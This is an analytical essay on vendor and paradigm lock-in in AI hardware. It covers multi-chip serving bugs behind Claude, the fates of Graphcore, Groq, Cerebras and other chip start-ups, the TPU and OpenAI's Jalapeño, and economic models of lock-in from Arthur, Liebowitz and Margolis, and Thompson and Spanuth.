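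*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trained production recommendation models as fast on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200, after changing AMD's libraries, the kernels and the models. Recommendation models rely heavily on lookup tables, so this doesn't establish that AMD would match Nvidia on a large language model. Together, the two projects make a large training run on AMD chips look feasible, but the main gap in the evidence is that no lab has published one.

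### Faults in serving Claude on three kinds of chip

A lab that uses several kinds of chip has to keep checking that they all give equally good results. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping bugs.

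One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. It was unrelated to the kind of chip. Another bug came from a faulty setting on TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who wrote in English could find Thai characters in the answer.

The remaining bug was in the XLA compiler. Claude computes the probability of each possible next token in BF16, but the part of the TPU that handles these numbers works natively in a 32-bit format, so XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. For example, 0.400 and 0.401 are distinct in 32 bits, but both round to about 0.4004 in BF16. As a result, the program sometimes dropped the most likely token.

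Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results on TPUs, though not on CPUs. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic fixed the problem by switching to an exact method and using more 32-bit arithmetic, which slightly slowed the program.

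Anthropic's usual tests had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A lab that moves a training run to another kind of chip could likewise see acceptable scores while a faulty kernel harms the model. When a model is only serving answers, fixing the bug is enough to make the next answer fine, but during training the error can get into the weights, and the lab may have to repeat days of work. Three bugs in one summer are too few to show that TPUs are less reliable than GPUs, but a lab has another compiler and set of kernels to check for each kind of chip it adds.

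### Who still depends on Nvidia?

*Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) estimates that Nvidia supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon most of the rest. Epoch AI data published in January 2026 put the total above 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. These estimates rely on financial reports and analysts' figures, and they include chips used for serving models as well as training them.

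Dependence on Nvidia varies a lot between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Researchers also still rely heavily on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from an investment firm, counts the research papers that mention each chip. Papers mentioning AMD rose from 251 to 472 in a year and those mentioning the Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but Nvidia was still far ahead.

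Vendor lock-in is therefore weakest for companies that design their own chips or can afford to write much of the software for another company's. It is also weaker in China, where US export controls limit access to Nvidia's chips. Smaller labs and university groups lack the staff to do this work and are under less pressure to switch.

Switching to these chips does not escape paradigm lock-in, because they all get their speed from multiplying dense matrices. TPUs and Trainium do this in systolic arrays, and Ascend chips and AMD's GPUs have their own matrix units. Zyphra changed the shapes of its layers for AMD's chips, but its model, like Pangu Ultra and V4, was still a stack of large matrix products trained with backpropagation. DeepSeek could even give its matrix library for Ascend the same programming interface as its library for Nvidia's GPUs, since both chips are built to run the same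 operation.

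## Why have specialized AI chip companies been overtaken by changes in neural networks?

Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD, all large companies, have made chips that took some work from Nvidia. Start-ups have also raised billions of dollars for AI chips, often with more unusual designs, but most have closed, changed direction or sold themselves to larger companies. The usual explanation is that neural networks change during the years it takes to design a chip. This explains much of what happened to Graphcore, a British company whose chip came out just as language models outgrew it, but less of what happened to the others. Groq even benefited from a change in neural networks.

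### Designing for networks that don't exist yet

Hooker estimates that a chip takes two to three years to develop and must then stay useful for more than three, so its designers need to guess what neural networks will look like five or six years ahead. A company that started designing a chip in early 2017, just before the transformer paper, would have begun selling it in 2019 or 2020 and needed customers until at least 2022. In 2017, AI chips were usually tested on image classifiers, but by 2022 many customers wanted to run language models thousands of times larger.

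Development times have not changed much, but costs have risen. In 2026, HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* still gave two to three years for the step from concept to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has put the cost of designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process at about $540 million. That figure includes software and testing and depends heavily on the chip, so it isn't directly comparable with Hooker's $30–80 million.

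Nvidia's chips also improve while a rival is designing its own. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years. If a start-up takes three years to design a chip, the chip must offer 2.7 times as much computing power per dollar as the GPUs on sale when work began just to match the GPUs it will compete with at launch. To stay level for another three years, it must offer about seven times as much. Specializing in one task can bring gains that large, but they are useful only if customers still need that task done.

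### Graphcore's first two chips

Graphcore's founders, Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, began planning the company in 2012, set it up in 2016 and shipped hardware to early customers in 2018, according to Peddie's *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*. Their chip, the intelligence processing unit (IPU), has more than a thousand small cores, each of which runs its own program and has its own memory beside it. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2019) reports that the first generation had about 0.3 GB of this on-chip memory, with a total bandwidth of 45 TB/s. That was far faster than a GPU's main memory.

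The IPU suited several ideas that run badly on GPUs. *Evaluating Emerging AI/ML Accelerators* (2023) explains that each IPU core can fetch numbers from scattered places in its memory without slowing down. Graphcore also supplied software for sparse matrices. The company bet that neural networks would become sparser and more irregular, but they mostly became larger. The table compares how many chips are needed just to hold some well-known networks, at two bytes per weight.

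| Network | Weights | Size | First-generation IPUs | Second-generation IPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images, 2015) | 26 million | 0.05 GB | 1 | 1 |
| BERT-large (language, 2018) | 340 million | 0.68 GB | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-2 (language, 2019) | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-3 (language, 2020) | 175 billion | 350 GB | about 1,150 | about 390 |

Graphcore's second-generation chip would have been a good chip for the language models of 2018. *Introducing 2nd Generation IPU Systems for AI at Scale* (Toon, 2020) announced it in July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Graphcore had tripled the on-chip memory to 0.9 GB, but GPT-3 was more than 500 times larger than BERT-large, a 2018 model. Graphcore sold the chips in machines of four, at a list price of $32,450 per machine (Moor Insights & Strategy, *The Graphcore Second-Generation IPU*, 2020). Holding GPT-3's weights in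 on-chip memory would have taken 98 machines, which would have cost about $3.2 million. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, so training GPT-3 would have filled the memory of about 3,100 chips.

### What the external memory changed

According to Moor Insights & Strategy, Graphcore added external memory to its second generation because models had outgrown the first. Toon announced up to 450 GB for each four-chip machine and promised support for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Graphcore's datasheet, *Product description*, lists at most 256 GB, but the machines tested in *Evaluating Emerging AI/ML Accelerators* had 448 GB. With either amount, GPT-3's weights fitted into one or two machines instead of 98.

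The external memory was much slower, however, at 20 GB/s per machine according to slides by Graphcore (2024). Toon gave its bandwidth as 180 TB/s, but that figure must describe the 3.6 GB on the chips, because it is roughly what the on-chip memories of four IPUs reach together. At 20 GB/s, reading GPT-3's 350 GB once takes 17.5 seconds, and a model generating text for one user has to read its weights again for every token. Five 80 GB Nvidia A100s could hold the same weights and read them in about 34 milliseconds.

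Batches would have to be enormous to hide the delay. A four-chip machine performs about 1,000 TFLOP/s, so by the roofline rule, its ridge point for external memory is 50,000 FLOPs per byte, compared with 153 for an A100. To stay busy, the machine would have to pass about 50,000 tokens through a layer before loading the next one. But the weights of a single GPT-3 layer already fill its on-chip memory, so the results for all those tokens would have to go through the slow memory too. *Space Efficient Sequence Alignment for SRAM-Based Computing* (2023), which used IPUs to compare DNA sequences, found the external memory "too slow for most computations" and useful mainly as a buffer.

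Graphcore chose cheaper DDR4 memory over high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that Nvidia places next to its GPUs. It told an industry conference that HBM was expensive and limited in capacity, according to ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Colossus Mk2 IPU at Hot Chips 33*. *Towards Neural Path Tracing in SRAM* (2023) describes the choice as giving up bandwidth for size. This was sensible if the busiest part of a network fitted on the chip. Graphcore's next chip, Bow, had a faster clock but the same amount of on-chip memory.

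### Why Graphcore failed

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Graphcore was selling very little even before most companies wanted large language models. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it had sales of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million, according to Alliance News' *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. Those sales equal about 83 machines at the 2020 list price. Plenty of companies still bought GPUs to run networks that would have fit in the Graphcore chips' memory.

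According to xpu.pub, a site about processors, Graphcore's IPU beat Nvidia's chips on some workloads but was not much better overall, and its software was less complete. Graphcore's own benchmarks were less impressive than they looked. SemiAnalysis objects that the company compared 16 IPUs with eight Nvidia A100s, although each IPU has about the same chip area as an A100, and that it picked a small model that hid the IPU's shortage of memory. Peddie attributes Graphcore's difficulties to the cost of leaving CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

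Graphcore also lost important customers. Tweakers' *Britse AI-chipfabrikant Graphcore wordt overgenomen door SoftBank* reports that a deal with Microsoft fell through and that US export rules forced the company out of China. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Gobbled Up By SoftBank Owner of UK Chip Companies* reports that Dell promoted Graphcore's machines and was late to sell Nvidia's. It suggests that other server makers would have hesitated to sell IPUs for fear of annoying Nvidia.

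Problems with software and sales probably hurt Graphcore first, and the design of its chip, the IPU, then prevented a recovery. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, demand for AI chips rose enormously, but mostly for running models too large for the IPU's fast memory. Even with the same weak sales, a company whose chip ran those models well could have found new investors. In July 2024 SoftBank bought Graphcore for what Peddie estimates at $500–600 million, less than the roughly $700 million that investors had put in. SoftBank has since added $457 million, and Graphcore is working with Ampere, another SoftBank company, on a chip called Izanagi.

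### Nervana and Wave Computing

Nervana and Wave Computing dropped out before GPT-3 existed. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and spent three years developing its chips, which used HBM and multiplied dense matrices, as GPUs do. Nervana's more unusual idea was Flexpoint, a number format in which many numbers share one exponent, but Intel later replaced it with BF16. In December 2019, a month after showing the finished chips, Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, a rival start-up, and soon stopped work on Nervana's training chip.

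Delay is the more likely cause of Nervana's failure, since networks had not moved away from its design and Intel had plenty of money. Nvidia had been selling GPUs with Tensor Cores since 2017, so by late 2019 Nervana's chip had to compete with mature hardware and software.

Wave Computing designed a dataflow chip, in which thousands of small processors pass results directly to each other and start work as soon as their inputs arrive. The chip needed a compiler that could spread a whole network across all those processors, which is much harder than writing a library of separate kernels. Wave bought MIPS, an older processor company, in 2018, filed for bankruptcy in April 2020, and emerged the next year under the name MIPS, without its AI chip business. Wave ran short of money while convolutional networks were still common, so a lack of capital and customers explains its failure better than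 a change in networks does.

### Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova

Groq's chip has even less memory than Graphcore's, but it found a market in running language models. In 2020 the company showed the chip running ResNet-50, which fits easily in its 230 MB of memory. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 576 of these chips in nine racks, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Together, the chips hold 132 GB, slightly less than the weights would take up at two bytes each, so Groq must store at least some of the weights in a shorter format.

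With hundreds of chips, Groq's system gives each user about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many as an H100. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of text generation, and Groq's on-chip memory reads data at about 80 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s on an H100. The compiler also plans every step in advance, so no chip waits for an unpredictable delay elsewhere. A design meant for small networks with quick answers therefore also suits very large ones, as long as somebody pays for hundreds of chips. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology for a reported $20 billion and hired Groq's founder and main engineers, and this deal, more than any change in neural networks, ended Groq's role as an independent rival.

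Cerebras makes one chip out of an entire silicon wafer. Its third generation has about 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory, according to *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025). Holding GPT-3's weights in on-chip memory would take eight of these wafers, or about 390 second-generation IPUs. To train larger models, Cerebras keeps the weights in separate memory units and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. Cerebras survived the growth of models partly because it started with far more memory per chip. Its main selling point, like Groq's, is now fast text generation. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from Cerebras in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. Relying on OpenAI is a risk because it is now making its own inference chip.

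SambaNova's chips are reconfigurable, so a compiler can connect their units to match the flow of data through a particular network. The company first targeted both training and inference but now concentrates on inference. In early 2026 it announced its SN50 chip, more than $350 million in new funding and a partnership with Intel. It claims that three levels of memory, from small and fast to large and slow, will let the SN50 serve models with over 10 trillion weights. SoftBank is to be the chip's first customer, with deliveries due in the second half of 2026. SambaNova's hardware could adapt to new kinds of network, so its difficulties are more likely to come from the cost of competing with Nvidia in software and production.

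### Why the TPU survived

Google's first TPU went into service in 2015, before the transformer existed. Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that plain multilayer networks made up 61% of its work, LSTMs 29% and convolutional networks 5%. By late 2022, transformers accounted for more than half of the work on Google's fourth-generation TPU, and recurrent networks had almost disappeared. Google's designers didn't need to predict this change because they had specialized in matrix multiplication, which all of these networks use, and a grid that multiplies matrices for an LSTM can also do so for a transformer's attention.

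The first TPU still had a serious flaw similar to Graphcore's. Its external memory ran at only 34 GB/s, so the chip had to use each weight it loaded about 1,350 times to run at full speed. Jouppi's team found that this limited the plain networks and the LSTMs, which together made up 90% of the TPU's work. The chip also used 8-bit integers and was not meant for training.

Google was able to correct these mistakes in its second TPU, announced in 2017, which had HBM with at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth and a number format suitable for training. Google ran its own services on the chips, so it didn't have to persuade outside customers to rewrite their software, and its engineers knew which programs were slow. Graphcore, by contrast, needed sales of one chip to pay for the next. A start-up selling the first TPU to outside customers might well never have built a second.

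### Etched and Taalas

Etched, an American start-up, went further than Google by designing a chip for only one kind of network, the transformer. When it announced the chip, Sohu, in June 2024, it said that removing the circuits for other networks left room for much more arithmetic. It claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would generate over 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Etched also acknowledged that Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks.

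The field has since moved slightly away from this bet, towards hybrids such as Nemotron and Qwen3.5 that use full attention in only some of their layers. Whether a transformer chip could run them depends on how much of the order of operations Etched fixed in silicon. Etched's chips also have very large systolic arrays, which lose speed on small batches and awkward matrix shapes, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

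Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the weights of one trained model into a chip's circuits, so the chip never has to load them. Its first product, shown in February 2026, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the company says it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Meta had released that model 19 months earlier, in July 2024.

Taalas hopes to avoid the timing problem by replacing chips quickly instead of making them flexible. It keeps most of the design fixed and changes only two layers of wiring for each new model, which it says takes about two months. This works best for a model that its owner expects to use unchanged for a year or more, such as one in a voice assistant. The approach is harder to use for frontier models. At 8 billion weights per chip, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need about 200 chips, each with its own wiring, and a new version would make all of them obsolete.

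### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) presented Jalapeño in June as a chip built from scratch for language model inference, and said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both figures can be right if the first months went into building a team and planning. But production comes after tape-out and will grow gradually through 2027, with most of it late in the year. Most of the chips will therefore arrive more than three years after the project began, which is no faster than the schedule in Hooker's essay.

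OpenAI dealt with the uncertainty by making its Jalapeño chip fairly general. It has a systolic array like a TPU's, but it also handles small matrices well. Its HBM4 memory, the newest generation, has a bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s. An improved version now in production tests should reach 13,400 TFLOP/s in a 4-bit format, which puts its ridge point at about 870 FLOPs per byte, compared with 1,125 for the B200. OpenAI also decided against separate chips for reading prompts and generating answers, since the balance between the two keeps changing. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, told Tom's Hardware that the team avoided unnecessary risks (*OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*).

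In early tests on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 at peak throughput, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Shan and colleagues watched some of these tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests used single questions instead of long exchanges. They also point out that Jalapeño's real competitor is Nvidia's newer Rubin, which was already reaching customers. They estimate that Jalapeño does more work per watt than Rubin and costs about the same per token.

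OpenAI uses its coding models to address the software problem that hurt Graphcore. Every new family of models still needs new kernels for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, but the coding models write many of them, and the company's engineers got three models they had not planned for running fast within two months. OpenAI also used the coding models to help design the chip. In November, it estimated that their suggestions had reduced the area of the matrix unit's basic circuits by about 10%.

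AMD is using the same models to improve its own chips, so this won't give OpenAI a lasting lead over other chip designers. It could still reduce the timing problem for all of them, because designers who can finish a chip sooner have to guess less about future networks. Capital matters too, and OpenAI, like Google, is the first customer for its own chips. On 1 December, Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed an unconfirmed report of talks to install 300 megawatts of the chips in one data centre. At the power draw per rack that Shan and colleagues give, 300 megawatts is enough for at most 240,000 chips.

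## Do economic theories of lock-in fit AI hardware?

Economic theories of lock-in fit AI hardware only in part. They start from increasing returns to adoption, which means that each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next. This applies to AI chips because a company with few customers can't easily pay for good software, and without good software it struggles to win customers. Nvidia's position, however, looks less permanent than the simplest theory predicts. For dense matrix multiplication, the theory explains how the field could have settled on a worse machine, but nobody has shown that it did.

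### How chance can settle a market

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which he later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys one unit and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

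Suppose that a buyer of the second kind values A at 8 and B at 10, and that every past adoption of a technology adds 0.2 to its value. This buyer chooses A if

8 + 0.2 × (adoptions of A) > 10 + 0.2 × (adoptions of B)

which is true once A leads by more than 10 adoptions. Buyers who prefer A choose it anyway, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead only grows. If the other buyers' values are the mirror image, everyone chooses B once B leads by more than 10.

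Until then, each purchase is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Eventually one technology gets 11 ahead, after 121 purchases on average if undecided buyers follow their natural preference. If the two start level, each has an even chance of winning. If A gets five ahead, its chance rises to 73%, even though neither technology has changed.

In this example neither technology is better overall, so the lock-in does little harm. Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists critical of lock-in theory, discuss another of Arthur's examples, in which lock-in does more harm. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first ten adopters, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 each time. Each buyer does best by choosing A, so nobody tries B. The first 100 buyers gain 1,450 in total from A, but they would have gained 1,750 if they had all chosen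 B.

A subsidy may not fix this. In the first example, if A leads by 15, a buyer who prefers B still gains 1 more from A. A subsidy of less than 1 on B therefore does not change that buyer's choice, and after ten more purchases of A, such a buyer would gain 3 more from A. Arthur warns that a subsidy large enough to help the losing technology may lead the whole market to adopt it. He also notes that lock-in may not occur if the gains from adoption eventually level off, because both technologies can then share the market.

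### Keyboards, reactors and video recorders

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his typewriter's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and other manufacturers copied it. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were then locked into it. Few learned the rival Dvorak layout because Dvorak machines were rare, and the machines were rare because few typists had learned the layout.

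David repeated a claim that typists would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reject his account, citing their earlier study of the keyboard's history. The ten-day claim is also hard to reconcile with lock-in. If it were true, a company with a large typing pool could have retrained its staff and profited within weeks, whatever other companies did.

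Nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to AI chips, because both are expensive machines that engineers improve with experience. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that the light-water reactor came to dominate because of early adoption and heavy development, notably for the US Navy's submarines, even though many considered it inferior. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts this explanation and adds that gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed likely to dominate. The GPU had a similar head start, funded by sales to gamers. But it is hard to prove that light water was inferior, since operators never got as much experience with the other designs.

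Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of early events. Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees, which would mean different things for AI chips:

| Degree | Definition | What it would mean for chips built for dense matrices |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists but does no harm | They are as good as any alternative |
| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | Researchers learned too late that another kind of machine would have been better |
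| Third | People know of a better alternative that is worth the cost of switching, and still don't take it | Labs could gain by moving to another kind of machine now, or knowingly passed one over |

Only the last of these is an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis say they know of no convincing case of it. They use the history of video recorders to show how a market can escape an early lead. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for two years, but its cassettes held less tape than those of the rival VHS format. In 1977 RCA launched a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. By 1983 Beta's world share was 12%.

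Liebowitz and Margolis cite technical reviews that found no consistent difference in picture quality between VHS and Betamax, though *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, still lists VHS as an inferior technology that won. The case is only mildly reassuring about AI chips, because most households had not yet bought a recorder in 1977 and could choose VHS without giving anything up, while an AI lab may have years of code written for its current chips.

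Liebowitz and Margolis set a demanding test for inefficient lock-in. They don't count staying put as inefficient if organising a joint switch would cost more than it gained, and they treat the result as bad luck if nobody knew about the better option. In his reply, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David calls their three degrees of path dependence "at best" of limited use and argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail.

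How a theory treats ignorance matters most for AI hardware. Lock-in can itself cause ignorance, because labs learn most about the machines they already use. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a later model by Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and shows how good it is. In this model, individual buyers stop experimenting too early, while a central planner might pay for more trials because everyone would benefit from the results. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this failure is avoidable in principle. The AI field could therefore be making an avoidable mistake by testing too few alternatives, even if no one can yet name one that is better than current hardware.

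### Do GPUs have increasing returns?

The clearest evidence of increasing returns is in software. Mince and colleagues found that PyTorch functions failed far more often on a TPU than on a GPU. They also tested newer versions of both chips, and 28% of the PyTorch functions became at least 1.5 times as fast on the newer GPU, compared with only 9% on the newer TPU. This would be consistent with programmers tuning PyTorch mostly for GPUs, but the two upgrades were not equal, since the newer GPU was a far larger chip than the older one.

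A rich company can pay programmers to write good software for its own chips, as Google did for its TPUs with JAX. The advantage of good software therefore goes to whichever chip programmers work on, and spending can partly make up for having few users.

Arthur also stresses learning by using, in which experience with a technology leads to better versions of it. FlashAttention and the faster exponentials on Nvidia's later chips fit this description, since programmers found each bottleneck by running transformers on GPUs. The effect is hard to measure because GPUs have also become cheaper for their speed through better manufacturing, which rival chip companies can buy too.

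Economies of scale come from spreading the cost of a design over many chips. International Business Strategies estimates that a 5-nanometre design costs $540 million. A company that makes 100,000 chips would pay $5,400 per chip for the design, compared with $540 for a million chips and $270 for two million. The saving is large at first and then levels off, which is the exception in Arthur's model. Scale therefore keeps out small companies but gives Nvidia little extra protection against Google or Amazon.

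Network effects are weaker for chips than for railways. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains that a track gauge is more useful to a railway if more of the railways it connects to use it. AI labs don't need to connect their chips to one another's. But because so many others use Nvidia's chips, a lab that uses them can hire people who know CUDA, find answers to common problems and run new code on the day it comes out.

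### When buyers leave general-purpose chips

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, ask when users who are locked in to a dominant technology leave it. For decades, CPUs had increasing returns. Sales paid for better chips, which attracted more users, whose purchases paid for further improvements, so specialised chips rarely stayed ahead for long.

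In their model, a buyer compares one specialised chip with the series of ever better general chips that the same money would buy. Let r be the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement in general chips, and let T be the number of years that series would last. The specialised chip is worth buying if

its initial speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over those years, compared with the first one. T depends on how many specialised chips the maker sells, since a larger number spreads the design cost and lowers the price. With a design cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 per chip and general chips that last four years, Thompson and Spanuth find these minimum sales:

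| Speed-up from specialising | General chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | General chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The table explains why so many companies began designing AI chips when progress in CPUs slowed, but its exact numbers should be read with caution. At sales of 27,000 units, the specialised chip costs nearly 12 times as much as a general one, so T is about 46 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip.

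The formula gives a more realistic result for today's competition between GPUs and more specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth count the GPU as specialised, but it is the general option compared with a chip that only runs language models. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs means an improvement of about 39% a year. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as a GPU and costs $540 million to design and an assumed $5,000 per unit to make. If buyers replace GPUs every four years, the maker has to sell about 120,000 chips, and T is a little under four years. OpenAI could pass that number with the data centre it is reportedly discussing, which has enough power for up to 240,000 of its chips. A start-up that sold 10,000 would have to recover $54,000 in design costs from each.

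The cost of rewriting software raises these thresholds. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a 100,000-line program costs about $1 million, at $11 per line. This discourages users from leaving general chips and from returning to them later.

Users who stay on general-purpose chips while others move to specialised ones end up in what Thompson and Spanuth call the "slow lane". As users leave, fewer sales pay for better general-purpose chips, so these improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to leave. Between the mid-2000s and the late 2010s, Intel's fixed costs rose from 60% to more than 100% of its variable costs. Specialised chips do best on regular, parallel work that needs few memory accesses and little numerical precision. A neural network method that lacks these features, such as SLIDE with its scattered lookups, has to rely on CPUs, which improve more slowly.

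Thompson and Spanuth expected many specialised chips to use older, cheaper manufacturing processes, but the leading AI accelerators use some of the newest. Sales of these accelerators help pay for factories that can also make better CPUs, so applications that still rely on CPUs may fall behind less than Thompson and Spanuth feared.

Nvidia's customers could face the same problem. If the largest AI companies moved most of their work to their own chips, universities and small labs would have to cover more of the cost of each new GPU. That is a long way off, because Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI computing power.

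### Large buyers, owners and adapters

Arthur's model assumes an endless supply of small buyers, but a few companies buy a large share of all AI chips. In the first example, suppose A has 20 adoptions and B has 5, so that every ordinary buyer chooses A. A company that naturally prefers B and needs 30 units would lose 1 per unit by choosing B, or 30 in total. But after its purchase, B would lead by 15 and everyone else would choose B. One large buyer can therefore reverse a lock-in, and will want to if somebody compensates it for the loss.

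The maker of B has a reason to pay early adopters. Arthur's model leaves this out because it covers technologies that nobody owns. In the example where A starts at 10 and B at 4, suppose nobody has adopted A yet. The first ten buyers of B would need 6 each in compensation and the next ten would need 3 each, after which B is worth as much as A was at the start. A little over 90 is therefore enough to get adoption of B, the better technology, started, and buyers gain 300 in total from it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an owner who can capture some of that gain will pay early adopters, though the owner of A may respond with its own subsidies.

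Chip companies behave much like these owners. Nvidia paid for CUDA years before it had a large market, Google is paying to make PyTorch run well on TPUs, and Huawei has sent engineers to DeepSeek. Railway companies did similar things. They understood that adoption leads to more adoption and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred, according to a review of Doug Puffert's history of track gauges quoted in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010).

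An unusual learning algorithm often has no owner. Researchers publish their methods, so if a company spent heavily to prove that a sparse or irregular network works, competitors would copy it. Arthur's assumption that no one owns the technologies is therefore more realistic for paradigm lock-in than for vendor lock-in. A start-up that owns an unusual chip can try to fund algorithms for it, but it would capture only part of their value.

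Adapters also weaken lock-in by letting users of one technology share in the benefits of another's popularity. PyTorch acts as an adapter when a model written for an Nvidia GPU also runs on a TPU. Arthur notes that his barriers still appear when the value of each technology depends on adoptions of both, but an adapter moves them further out. In the worked case, if a share c of the value of each adoption carries over to the rival, a buyer who prefers B switches to A only when A leads by more than 10 / (1 − c).

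| Share that carries over | Lead that locks the market | Average purchases before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 121 |
| 50% | 21 | 441 |
| 90% | 101 | 10,201 |
| All | No lead is enough | Never |

A good adapter can delay lock-in for longer than the market lasts. Popular models carry over well from one AI chip to another, but their speed carries over less well, because kernels tuned for one chip don't help much on another. Research that relies on rare operations or custom CUDA code carries over least.

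PyTorch makes it harder for a chip that isn't built for dense matrices to compete. If improvements to models carry over among Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, adopting any one of them adds to the lead of all three. A chip that can't run the same operations efficiently gets none of the benefit and has to catch up with all three.

In Arthur's basic model, the losing technology's market share shrinks towards zero. Google and Amazon have a large share of AI computing power alongside Nvidia, so the market doesn't look locked in to one vendor. But nearly all of these chips, whoever makes them, are built for dense matrix products. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but the same would happen if dense matrix products were simply the best option.

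### What would show inefficient lock-in?

A price difference between vendors isn't enough to show inefficient lock-in. Even if a TPU serves a model more cheaply than an Nvidia chip, a small company can reasonably stay with Nvidia if switching would cost more than it would save. Better evidence would be a group of small companies that could share the cost of porting their software and would clearly gain from doing so, but didn't.

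Evidence of paradigm lock-in would have to include a machine and a learning algorithm that together produce equally good models at a lower total cost, including the cost of new chips and software. Labs would also have to know this, or be able to find out for less than the information was worth, and still not switch. Suppose ten labs each spend $1 billion a year on training, a different kind of machine would save each of them 30%, and developing the chip and its software costs $2 billion. A lab that paid for this alone would need almost seven years to recover its money, longer than most chips stay useful, while ten labs that split the bill would need eight months. If they knew these figures and still stayed with dense chips because each was waiting for the others, that would be inefficient lock-in.

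Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why no company had spent the $2 billion and sold the chip to all ten. The answer would have to be a specific obstacle, such as customers' refusal to commit before the software existed or competitors' ability to copy the algorithm for free.

The existing cases fall short of this standard. DeepSeek dropped its LogFMT number format because GPUs converted numbers to it too slowly. To call the GPU's design a mistake, someone would have to show that faster conversion is worth the chip space it would need. The evidence on capsule networks is weaker still, since nobody has made them work well on large images.

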